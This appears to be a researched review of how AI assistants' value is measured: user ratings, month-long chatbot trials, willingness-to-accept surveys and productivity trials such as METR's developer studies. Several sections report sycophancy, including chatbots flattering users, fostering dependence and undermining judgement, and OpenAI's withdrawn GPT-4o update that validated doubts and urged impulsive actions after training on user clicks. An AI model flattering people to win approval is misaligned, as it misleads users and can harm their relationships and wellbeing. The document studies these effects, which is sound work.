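Comparing two versions of an assistant in the same week avoids much of this, since users of both see the same pop-up. It doesn't help if one version changes who rates, which could easily happen if that version makes people feel appreciated. People who were disappointed and stopped using the product leave no ratings. In customer service, the assistant's user is the human agent who answers the customer, but the rating often comes from the customer.

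Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated, the share that risked undermining users' judgement grew between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Claude may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. The mix of rated conversations may also have changed, because as models improve, fewer people click the thumbs-down over a basic mistake, and emotional conversations then make up a larger share of those rated. The researchers couldn't tell these explanations apart. They also warn that rated conversations differ from ordinary ones and may contain more problems.

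Experiments avoid this problem by asking every participant for a rating. Their participants are volunteers, often paid to discuss assigned topics, so they may not resemble ordinary users either. Still, the researchers know who answered and who dropped out, which a company can't easily learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### How ratings change over weeks

The remaining premise is that immediate benefits are accompanied by later ones. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond over a month to a chatbot that tries to befriend them. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal activity researchers can alter, and trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts this activity towards a particular behaviour. Here the behaviour was seeking a relationship with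 the user by joking, claiming feelings and taking a personal interest in them. They added or subtracted the vector at different strengths to produce five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to extremely warm.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 adults in the UK to one of the versions. Participants talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and after each session they rated it from 0 to 100 on several questions. At the first session, the warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones for being engaging. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more. A company that measured the lead after one conversation would have found it nearly three times as large as it was a month later.

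Mood followed a similar pattern. People felt better after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, by about 2.5 points on average, but this difference faded over the month. Participants also completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the four weeks, and the researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Warmth changed emotional health by 0.00 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 SD (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but a small effect over a month.

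That result compares warm chatbots with cold ones. The trial is much weaker evidence on whether using any chatbot for a month benefits people. Its comparison group, 1,506 people who had a single conversation at the start of the month, came from a separate study, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies.

Half the participants were randomly assigned to talk about emotional and personal matters, and the other half to discuss UK policy. At first, people found the personal conversations more engaging and likeable. After four weeks, those who'd had them were in worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy, by 0.06 SD. The effect is tiny, but it is in the opposite direction to the early ratings.

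The same trial gives a reason to distrust return visits as a measure of benefit. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month, and faster with the warm versions, even as those versions became less engaging. When the researchers sorted participants by how their answers had changed, 23% had come to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and another 45% had come to both want it and like it more. A company that counts visits would probably see both groups as satisfied.

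In a three-week study of flattery, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations on personal subjects, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these subjects because simple approval could do harm. People rated the flattering chatbot as more helpful than the neutral one throughout the study. They also felt increasingly understood by it, although it remembered nothing between sessions.

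Over the same period, people who used the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those who used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 SD. They did not spend less time with others. The researchers found no sign that feeling understood by a chatbot made people feel more understood by anyone else, or more willing to consider that they might be wrong, as support from a friend can do.

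The drop in satisfaction is small, and the team preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so another trial should replicate the result before anyone relies on it heavily. The comparison is also only between two kinds of chatbot, because the question about social satisfaction was in the weekly surveys, and people without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys. But this trial included a neutral version, which the experiments by Cheng and colleagues lacked, and participants still rated the flattering version higher.

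Ratings can also rise when the product stays the same. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team asked people to talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days, and analysed the 992 who finished and passed attention checks. The chatbot had access to earlier conversations in one group, a survey-based profile of the user in another, and no information about the user in the third. Ratings of usefulness and competence rose from day to day at about the same rate in all three groups, even though the third group used the same product throughout. People in that group may have learned to get more out of the chatbot, which would be a real gain, or they may just have got used to it.

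Meanwhile, people in two of the three groups became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The exception was the group whose chatbot had the survey profile. Without a group that used no chatbot, the researchers can't be sure what caused the decline, but the usefulness ratings alone wouldn't have shown it. Participants didn't always notice changes in their own behaviour either. Those whose chatbot remembered them revealed more about themselves with each session, and their disclosures increased faster than in the group whose chatbot knew nothing, but they didn't report confiding any more than that group did.

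### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. Among other changes, the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It gave no figures for how much each change contributed, so the clicks were probably one cause among several.

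Ratings also played a part in the decision to release the update. OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for flattery that it could use to check their doubts. It released the update because of the positive response from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

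The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It found that the new version complimented people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's account doesn't measure how the update affected them, so it is poor evidence about harm, though it is good evidence about how ratings can steer a release.

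User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was watching the weekend it discovered the problem. The company doesn't say how much the feedback contributed, but a large and varied group of users may well have complained about something a small test group enjoyed.

### What ratings do well, and whether later ones do better

It would be hard to find a better signal of plain failures than a thumbs-down. It costs almost nothing to collect and arrives soon enough for engineers to connect it to a particular change. The regretful users in Sharma and colleagues' study show that ratings can also detect more personal harms, if the user has noticed them. Nor do users reward every excess. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, moderately warm versions scored best, and people liked the warmest version less.

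Developers can also use ratings without fully reproducing their faults. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that undermine the user's judgement, generated up to 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the best. The selected replies were about as likely to undermine the user as the replies overall. The preference model didn't show the strong tilt towards such replies found in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it didn't reliably select against them either.

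In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is the best evidence that waiting before measuring satisfaction helps, since most of the warm versions' early lead in engagement had gone after a month. But asking people how helpful the chatbot was worked faster, because on that question the warm versions had no significant advantage over the month as a whole and the answers stayed fairly stable. This fits the finding that warmth had no measurable benefit for people's health.

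Ibrahim and colleagues tried both remedies on flattery, asking about helpfulness and repeating the question over three weeks, but people kept rating the flattering chatbot higher. Perhaps users can ignore a friendly tone when they judge advice but can't ignore agreement, because a reply that agrees with them looks correct. Cheng and colleagues found a result that fits this explanation. Their experiment varied both the warmth and the flattery of replies, and only flattery clearly raised the ratings of quality.

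A company could ask users how things turned out once they know. Joan can't judge on the day whether the assistant was right about her sister, but a month later she can say whether the two of them are speaking. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users periodically, and that developers could train preference models on long-term outcomes. These are only proposals so far, and both would take more work than collecting a thumbs-up. The company would have to reach people who had stopped using the assistant, and Joan still couldn't say how the month would have gone if she had rung her sister instead.

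## How much users would need to be paid to give assistants up

Joan gives up nothing when she clicks thumbs-up, so the click doesn't show how much a reply mattered to her. A researcher can learn more by offering her money to go without her assistant for a month. If she would refuse $200 but take $300, her willingness to accept is between those amounts. To answer sensibly, she has to weigh everything she expects to use the assistant for that month, from customer quotes to dinner ideas, against what she could do with the money.

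### From a price to a measure of welfare

Economists measure a buyer's gain from a product by consumer surplus, the most she would pay for it minus what she does pay. If Ahmed's assistant is worth $50 a month to him and his subscription costs $20, his surplus is $30. *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page by Nguyen that tracks such estimates, explains why his willingness to accept, the least he would take to give the assistant up, should also be $30. He would stop paying the $20 subscription, so another $30 would leave him as well off as before. A user of a free assistant saves nothing by stopping, so he would need to be paid its full value to him. Gross domestic product, the usual measure of an economy's size, includes the $20 Ahmed pays but not his $30 surplus.

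Researchers could instead ask what people would pay to get an assistant, but the answers tend to be lower than what people would need to be paid to give one up. *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) reports that the gap can be very large for free digital products, because people aren't used to paying for them and may name a low figure in protest. Economists generally prefer the second measure, called willingness to accept, for things people already have.

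The two questions can also involve different alternatives. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked people what they would pay, up to $10, for a weekly subscription to each of several models. The average bid was $2.96, and 18% of bids were zero. Someone who bids zero for one model may still use another for free, so these bids don't measure what people would lose without any AI. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) measured the value of AI help by having participants choose between jobs. They were willing to give up some pay for the help, especially when the AI could draft text and the task was creative.

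### One offer to each user

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, produced the main estimate for AI assistants. In March 2026 they surveyed 2,000 US users of generative AI through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept 1,908 responses. They asked each person whether they would go without any AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. They named four assistants as examples, including ChatGPT and Claude. Each person saw one sum, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

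A single answer says little about the person who gave it, because someone who refuses $20 might want $21 or $2,000. But chance decides who sees which offer, so the seven groups should be similar, and the share who accept at each price shows how willingness to accept varies across users. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to these shares:

Pr(accept $p) = Λ(α + β ln p), where Λ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

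The function Λ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. At an offer of $1, ln p is zero, so α alone sets the share who accept, and β sets how quickly that share grows as the offer rises. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the offer, raising it from $10 to $20 adds the same amount to α + β ln p as raising it from $100 to $200.

The median is the offer that half of users would accept. Λ equals one half when α + β ln p is zero, so the median is exp(−α/β), which came to $11.48.

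The mean is the area under the curve of people who would refuse, from $0 to $500:

mean = ∫₀⁵⁰⁰ [1 − Λ(α + β ln p)] dp

An example with four invented users shows why an area gives an average. They want $2, $8, $15 and $475 to give up their assistants. All four refuse any offer below $2, three quarters refuse offers between $2 and $8, half refuse offers between $8 and $15, and a quarter refuse offers between $15 and $475. Multiplying each share by the width of its range and adding the results gives $2 + $4.50 + $3.50 + $115 = $125, which is the average of the four prices.

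For the real survey, the area was $124.50. The researchers then multiplied it by the number of users and by twelve months:

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172.3 billion a year

The researchers estimated the number of users by applying a 56% adoption rate from a separate survey to the US population aged 18 to 64, so the total leaves out older users. The total is about twelve times the $14.2 billion they cite as estimated worldwide consumer revenue from such tools in 2025, and they conclude that users keep most of the benefit.

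### Why the mean is eleven times the median

The four invented users would need a mean payment of $125 and a median of $11.50, almost the same as the real figures. Three of them would stop for $15 or less, and the fourth user's price makes up nearly all of the total. The survey's mean is likewise far above its median because most users would give up AI for a modest sum, but a minority would refuse even large ones.

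The published mean and median determine the whole curve, although the following calculation is not in the paper. With a median of $11.48, the share who refuse an offer of $p is 1/(1 + (p/11.48)^β). The area under this curve up to $500 equals the mean of $124.50 only if β is about 0.41, which makes α about −1.00. The curve implies that a one-unit rise in ln p increases acceptance by an average of 8.5 percentage points over the seven offers, close to the 8.7 from the paper's regression with demographic controls.

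According to the recovered curve, 27% of users would accept $1 to give up AI for a month, while 29% would refuse $100. Because β is only 0.41, the share who refuse falls slowly at high prices. Once the offer is in the hundreds of dollars, doubling it persuades only about a fifth of the people still refusing. The mean therefore depends heavily on the price at which the researchers cut off the curve, as the table shows. Only the $500 row comes from the paper.

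| Highest price counted | Mean per month | Median per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $76 | $11.48 | $105 billion |
| $500 | $124.50 | $11.48 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $201 | $11.48 | $279 billion |
| $2,000 | $322 | $11.48 | $445 billion |

Raising the cap from $500 to $1,000 increases the mean by 62%, even with the same answers. Without a cap, this curve has no finite mean, because each doubling of the cap adds more than the last. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the $500 cap conservative, which is true in the sense that a higher cap could only increase the estimate. But the $172 billion estimate depends on the choice of cap as well as on the answers.

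The researchers report that 12% of respondents refused $500, whereas the recovered curve puts the share at nearly 18%, so the curve is probably too high at high offers. If only 12% refuse $500, no more than 12% would refuse any higher offer, so raising the cap from $500 to $1,000 could add at most 12% of $500, or $60, to the mean. The mean would then be below $185 instead of $201.

The median avoids the problem of the cap, but it can't replace the mean in calculating the total. Multiplying the median of $11.48 by the number of users and by twelve months gives only $16 billion, which would be right if every user were like the one in the middle. A total has to include the people who get a great deal out of AI, so it depends on their answers, which are the hardest to check.

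### Changes since 2024

In the first full survey, in July 2025, the mean was $98 and the total was $116 billion. Nguyen's page splits such changes into the effects of higher individual valuations, more users, and the two combined. For the paper's figures, this method attributes about $31 billion of the $56 billion rise to higher valuations, $19 billion to more users and $5 billion to the combination.

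The rise in the median is less clear, because the paper gives the 2025 figure as $3.39 in its main table but $2.27 elsewhere in the text, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. The median therefore grew either a little more than threefold or about fivefold by March 2026. A survey of 502 people in late 2024 found a median of only $0.52. For the same year, Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the total at $97 billion, in a newspaper article that Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes. The total can evidently be very large even when the typical user would give up AI for a very small amount.

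By July 2026, the total had reached $183 billion. Nguyen reports that the average valuation per user had fallen slightly since March, so the number of users must have grown by more than 6%. The average could have fallen without anyone valuing AI less than before, because people who took up assistants in those months may have less use for them than earlier users do.

### Who would ask for the most

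Frequency of use was the best predictor in the survey of how much people would need to be paid to give up AI. Regular users' median price was about $37 a month higher than infrequent users', after adjusting for other differences. Using AI for work added about $9. Prices did not differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

People who use AI more often ask for more money to give it up, a pattern that random answers wouldn't produce. Frequent users may get more out of AI, or they may have come to depend on it, and either would lead them to ask for more.

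The sample may also include too many heavy users, which would make the mean too high for the 115 million people it is supposed to represent. About a quarter of respondents had a paid subscription, counting those their employers paid for. At 56% adoption, that would be about 14% of all adults under 65. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used card payments by 174 million US consumers and found that only 2.9% were paying for at least one of the four big providers in April 2026, nearly all of them $30 a month or less. Employers' subscriptions and smaller providers explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

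The large surplus is consistent with few people paying for AI, because a subscription buys only an improvement on the free version, while the survey measures how much people would need to be paid to give up every version. Egan and colleagues also found that consumers have much weaker preferences for particular providers than for AI overall. Joan might want hundreds of dollars to give up all AI for a month but very little to switch from one assistant to another.

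### Does a high price mean the user is better off?

Nobody in the 2025 and 2026 surveys had to give anything up or received the money. People may answer such hypothetical questions carelessly, or refuse because they dislike the idea of a stranger paying them to stop. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this concern but reply that any bias is probably present in every wave, so changes over time are more informative than levels. Their reply supports the claim that the surplus grew, if the bias stayed constant while AI became more familiar and more common at work, but not the claims that the surplus is $172 billion or that it is twelve times revenue.

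Habit would be a problem even if every answer were sincere. The survey measures the price of losing the assistant temporarily. Without it, Joan now takes 20 minutes longer over each letter, although adopting it saved her only 10. If an hour is worth $30 to her and she writes 20 such letters a month, she will want $200 to go without the assistant for a month, but she gained only $100 a month by adopting it. The other $100 reflects her dependence on the assistant, and the survey counts it as a benefit. In the extreme case, Parfit's drug, a taker would demand a high price every morning to give up something that had never done him any good.

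The one-month period could bias the figure in either direction. The researchers suggest that people might want more than twelve times as much for a year, which would make the annual total too low. But someone who has lost a skill can relearn it, and Joan would then need less money for later months without an assistant than for the first. Evidence from Facebook doesn't settle the question. In their 2019 study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the median price for giving up Facebook was 2.7 times as high for two weeks as for one, and 4.5 times as high for a month. They interpreted this to mean that the loss grows faster than time. But a month is about 4.3 weeks, so the monthly price is close to proportional, and the second fortnight added less to the price than the first.

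Users may also misjudge what an assistant does for them. If Ahmed believes that his assistant saves him four hours a month, he might want $80 to give it up, and the survey would record $80 even if it really saves him one hour. The physicians and laboratory beginners described earlier show that such beliefs can be badly wrong even after weeks of use. Errors can also lower the price. The researchers point out that people may overlook AI built into search results and customer service, and the price they name will leave out any benefit they haven't noticed. It will also leave out unnoticed harms, such as the extra loneliness that Zhao and colleagues detected by paying people to stop using assistants.

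In their 2019 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged that a product can lock users in or harm them in ways they don't fully appreciate. They replied that the same is true of anything people buy, and that national statistics count those purchases anyway. This is a fair defence of using consumer surplus to supplement gross domestic product, which has the same fault and also leaves out free products. But it does little to show that people who would demand payment to give up a product are better off with it, because the fault still affects consumer surplus even if gross domestic product shares it.

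Their other, more useful reply is that researchers can vary what people know before asking for their price. For example, they could tell half the respondents what Zhao and colleagues found and see whether that half asks for less. This would show how much of the valuation depends on people not knowing that finding, though it wouldn't separate benefit from habit.

The 2026 paper also says it is not a full welfare analysis and lists addiction and loss of expertise among its omissions. The price a person would accept to give up a product doesn't measure the product's effects on other people. Some people also value a product they wish did not exist. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues examined this possibility in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, where parents bid for AI subscriptions.

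Given these limits, a high price is good evidence only that a user who already has AI, and has arranged her work around it, expects the coming month to be worse without it.

### Offers with real money

Researchers can test hypothetical answers by enforcing some of them. In their 2019 study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked US Facebook users whether they would give up the site for a month for a sum between $1 and $1,000, and carried out the choice of one respondent in every 200. They paid only after verifying that the person had stayed off Facebook. Nobody knew whose answer would count, so everyone had a reason to answer truthfully. The median sum users required was $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, but the 95% intervals, $32 to $72 and $27 to $52, overlap so much that the drop could be due to chance.

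Extreme answers remain a problem even when real money is involved. In *How much is social media worth?*, Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues (2018) ran auctions in which the person who asked for the least had to leave Facebook and was paid the second-lowest bid. Bidding honestly is the best strategy under this rule, because a winner's own bid doesn't affect the payment. In one auction, the researchers asked 133 students to bid on giving up Facebook for a year, and watched the winners deactivate their accounts. But 41 students declined to bid and two asked for more than $50,000. The researchers excluded these 43, and the remaining 90 bids had a mean of $2,076 and a median of $200. Counting the 43 as high bids would have tripled the median to $600.

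For AI assistants, the nearest equivalent is the trial by Zhao and colleagues, who offered participants $40 a week and blocked AI sites in their browsers. They tried only one price, so they can't trace a curve, but their recruitment figures allow a rough comparison with the hypothetical survey. Of the 7,900 ChatGPT users they screened, 2,895 said they would accept, or 37% if the researchers asked all of them. At the same price, about $173 a month, the curve recovered from the survey predicts that 75% would accept.

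The two groups differ, and the real offer came with surveys and tracking software that some people would refuse at almost any price. But the comparison gives no sign that hypothetical answers exaggerate how much people want to keep AI. People may agree more readily to give it up when they know they won't have to.

A lottery like the Facebook one would be a better test, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues list this kind of validation as future work. It would have selected ten of the 2,000 people in their March survey, and at the acceptance rates in the recovered curve, the payments would have totaled about $1,000. Checking that people stayed off assistants would be harder than paying them. A researcher can look up a single Facebook account, but Zhao and colleagues had to block 36 web addresses to keep people away from the common AI assistants.

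## Productivity trials and who gains from time saved

The amount Joan would want to be paid to give up her assistant depends partly on how many hours she thinks it saves her. Productivity trials measure how much time AI saves, or how much work people get done, by allowing AI for randomly chosen people or tasks. They can correct mistaken beliefs about speed, but they are weaker evidence of whether a faster worker is better off, because the employer may claim the time saved.

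### Trials on writing and office work

In an early trial, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 444 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own line of work, such as press releases, and randomly allowed some of them to use ChatGPT. According to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a regularly updated review by Imas, people with ChatGPT finished about 0.8 standard deviations faster, and evaluators who didn't know who had used it rated their work about 0.4 standard deviations higher. If completion times follow a bell curve, this gain in speed would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 79th percentile. People who had initially performed worse gained the most.

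The experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* used a newer model and a wider range of people. Between September and November 2025, 1,174 adults in Argentina received an email from a fictional boss about a business problem. They had to use several sources of information to write a reply with a diagnosis and a solution, and some could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The assistant raised scores by 1.24 SD among people with little or no education after high school and by 0.83 SD among those who had completed more than half of a university or similar course. This reduced the better-educated group's lead from 0.55 SD to 0.14 SD. Based on chat logs, some lead seems to have remained because better-educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organized their work with the assistant somewhat better.

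Both experiments used short tasks that required no knowledge of a particular firm, and the result can depend on the task. Imas describes a 2023 trial in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at BCG. On tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants with the model worked 25% faster, and evaluators rated their work 40% higher. On tasks beyond its abilities, they did 19 percentage points worse than consultants without it, apparently because they trusted confident wrong answers.

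Trials inside companies avoid this problem by letting people do their ordinary jobs. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months between September 2023 and October 2024. Half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside the email, document and meeting software they already used. Receiving a licence cut email time by 1.3 hours a week. For people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the estimated cut was 3.6 hours, or 31% of the time the average worker had previously spent on email. Time in meetings didn't change significantly, probably because workers can't shorten meetings on their own.

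The 3.6-hour figure comes from an instrumental variables calculation, the same method that turned the Nabla scribe's 9.5% overall saving into about 30% where it ran. The two published effects imply that the licence raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points, since 1.3 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 0.36. The calculation attributes the whole saving to regular users, so 3.6 hours is too high if less regular users, such as people who opened Copilot in a third of the weeks, also saved some time.

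Dillon and colleagues measured activity in Microsoft's programs but couldn't see the content of anyone's work. Regular users gained about four hours a week of uninterrupted time and appear to have finished documents faster, but they didn't write significantly more of them. The trial therefore shows that people spent less time on email, but not what they achieved with the time they saved.

### Counting code

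Software companies keep a record of finished work, which makes output easier to count. Cui and colleagues (2026) combined three randomized trials of a coding assistant at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, covering 4,867 developers. Developers who used the assistant completed 26% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review), and less experienced developers gained more.

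The gains differed widely between companies. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites a separate analysis by Cui and colleagues, in which access to the assistant raised weekly pull requests by 13 to 22% at Microsoft but by only about 8% at Accenture. Quality may also have changed. According to Imas, the share of successful builds (automated attempts to turn code into a working program) fell by 5.5 percentage points in the combined trials. Developers may have been guessing and checking more often.

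A developer with an assistant might also split the same work into more pull requests, or write longer code that does the same job, and either would look like higher productivity. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by defining the work before deciding who could use AI for it.

### METR's trial in early 2025

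Becker and colleagues ran this first trial at METR. They recruited 16 experienced developers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the developers had worked on them for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none if they thought it wouldn't help, so the trial estimates the effect of being allowed to use AI. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude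 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Because the coin flip applied to tasks, every developer worked in both conditions. That removes much of the noise from differences between fast and slow developers, and it is the reason a trial with only 16 people could detect anything. The researchers measured the change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI banned) − 1

Over 246 tasks, developers took an estimated 19% longer when they could use AI. The estimate uses the developers' forecasts to adjust for the difficulty of each task. Its 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, which is compatible with almost no slowdown but not with the speedup that nearly everyone expected.

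For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers had forecast 76 minutes with it. Among experts who read a description of the trial, those in economics predicted 61 minutes and those in machine learning predicted 62. The measured time was 119 minutes. After finishing all their tasks, the developers still believed AI had cut the time to 80 minutes.

The trial also relied on the developers to report how long each task took. But they had observed those times, whereas they could only guess how long the same task would have taken in the other condition.

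The researchers examined 21 features of the trial that might have caused the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence for the other ten. Many of the five are particular to the setting, so the result doesn't show that AI slows developers down in general. Only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before, although 93% had used language models. The result dates from February to June 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since then.

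### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were starting to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reports on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in completion time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16 developers) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
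| Follow-up, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI probably speeds these developers up, and by more than estimated, because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were missing from the data.

Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Someone who finds AI very helpful might agree to work without it for $150 an hour but not for $50, so the lower rate probably drove away more of the people whom AI helps most. METR believes that rising expectations of AI mattered more than the pay, but the trial can't separate the two effects. The ten developers who returned were also those still willing to work without AI, so it is risky to read their figures as a swing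 from +19% to −18%.

Developers who took part chose which tasks to submit. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Some developers also left submitted tasks undone when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks in that condition. If developers abandon the longest of these tasks, working without AI looks faster than it is.

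Agents also made time hard to measure. A developer can set an agent to work on one task and turn to another while waiting. If the agent takes an hour and needs ten minutes of the developer's attention, it isn't obvious which figure to report, and counting the full hour toward both tasks would make AI look slow. Some developers also said that code quality, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they had used AI, so the trial sometimes compared times for work that wasn't equivalent.

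### How withholding three tasks can hide most of a gain

Suppose Priya, an invented developer, has ten tasks to do. The table lists how long each would take her in both conditions.

| Task | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Submitted to the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct an error message | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2. Rename a setting | 1 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 3. Fix a crash | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 4. Write a test | 2 | 1.5 | Yes |
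| 5. Update an old component | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 6. Speed up a search | 3 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 7. Repair a login page | 3 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 8. Import data from a rival program | 6 | 1.5 | No |
| 9. Rewrite a module in another language | 8 | 2 | No |
| 10. Build a dashboard | 12 | 2.5 | No |
| Submitted tasks only | 14 | 13 | |
| All tasks | 40 | 19 | |

Priya can see that the last three tasks would take her 26 hours if AI were banned and 6 hours with the agent, so she doesn't submit them. The coin flips properly randomize the other seven. With many developers like her, the trial would report a saving of 1 hour in 14, or 7%, although AI more than halves the time for her whole list.

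Changing the type of average doesn't make the estimate reliable. Becker and colleagues used a regression on the logarithm of time, which gives the percentage change in each task the same weight, however long the task is. By that measure, the time saved is about 3.5% for the seven submitted tasks and about 37% for all ten.

METR points out that withholding seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the distortion. But a minority of tasks can still distort the result if they take up much of a developer's time. Priya withheld three tasks out of ten, and they accounted for nearly two thirds of her hours without AI.

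The full list can also exaggerate her gain. Perhaps she would never have built the dashboard by hand, because it was worth two or three hours to her but not twelve. In that case she spent 2.5 hours on a dashboard she could have done without, rather than saving 9.5 hours.

METR (2026) separates the tasks people did before AI from the tasks they choose once they have it. In its example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time a pull request takes, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day.

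- The old tasks took 8 hours and would now take 6, and 8 ÷ 6 is a gain of 33%.
- The new tasks take 8 hours and would once have taken 12, and 12 ÷ 8 is a gain of 50%.
- If the value of her day is √(documents × pull requests), it rises from 4 to 5.66, a gain of 41%.

The order of these figures holds more generally:

gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

The gain on old tasks leaves out the benefit of doing more of the work that AI speeds up. The gain on new tasks counts all of the new work as work she would have done without AI. When AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, the same formula gives 67%, 124% and 200%, so choosing the wrong tasks matters more as AI improves.

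The ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. METR acknowledges that the ordering could even reverse in practice. This could happen if people misjudge how much AI helps, as did the developers in METR's first trial, who believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

### What METR has tried since

METR's account of the follow-up lists several alternatives. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to work without AI. Another option is to randomly assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which gives them less reason to withhold particular tasks. But developers who won't give up AI for half their work are unlikely to accept the chance of losing it for all of it. The trial would also need many more developers, because each would be in only one condition.

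METR could also give everyone the same task. It tried a version of this in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which gave participants eight working hours to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. With Fable 5, people took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8 times. Assigning the task prevents participants from withholding their best ones, and people have less reason to refuse to take part when both groups get a capable model. But the pilot compares a new assistant with an old one, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with having no AI.

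Researchers can use records of people's work to estimate time saved without barring anyone from using AI. For an exploratory study, METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff, covering work done in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to get the same results without AI. Dividing that estimate by the time the staff actually spent gave savings factors between about 1.5 and 13.

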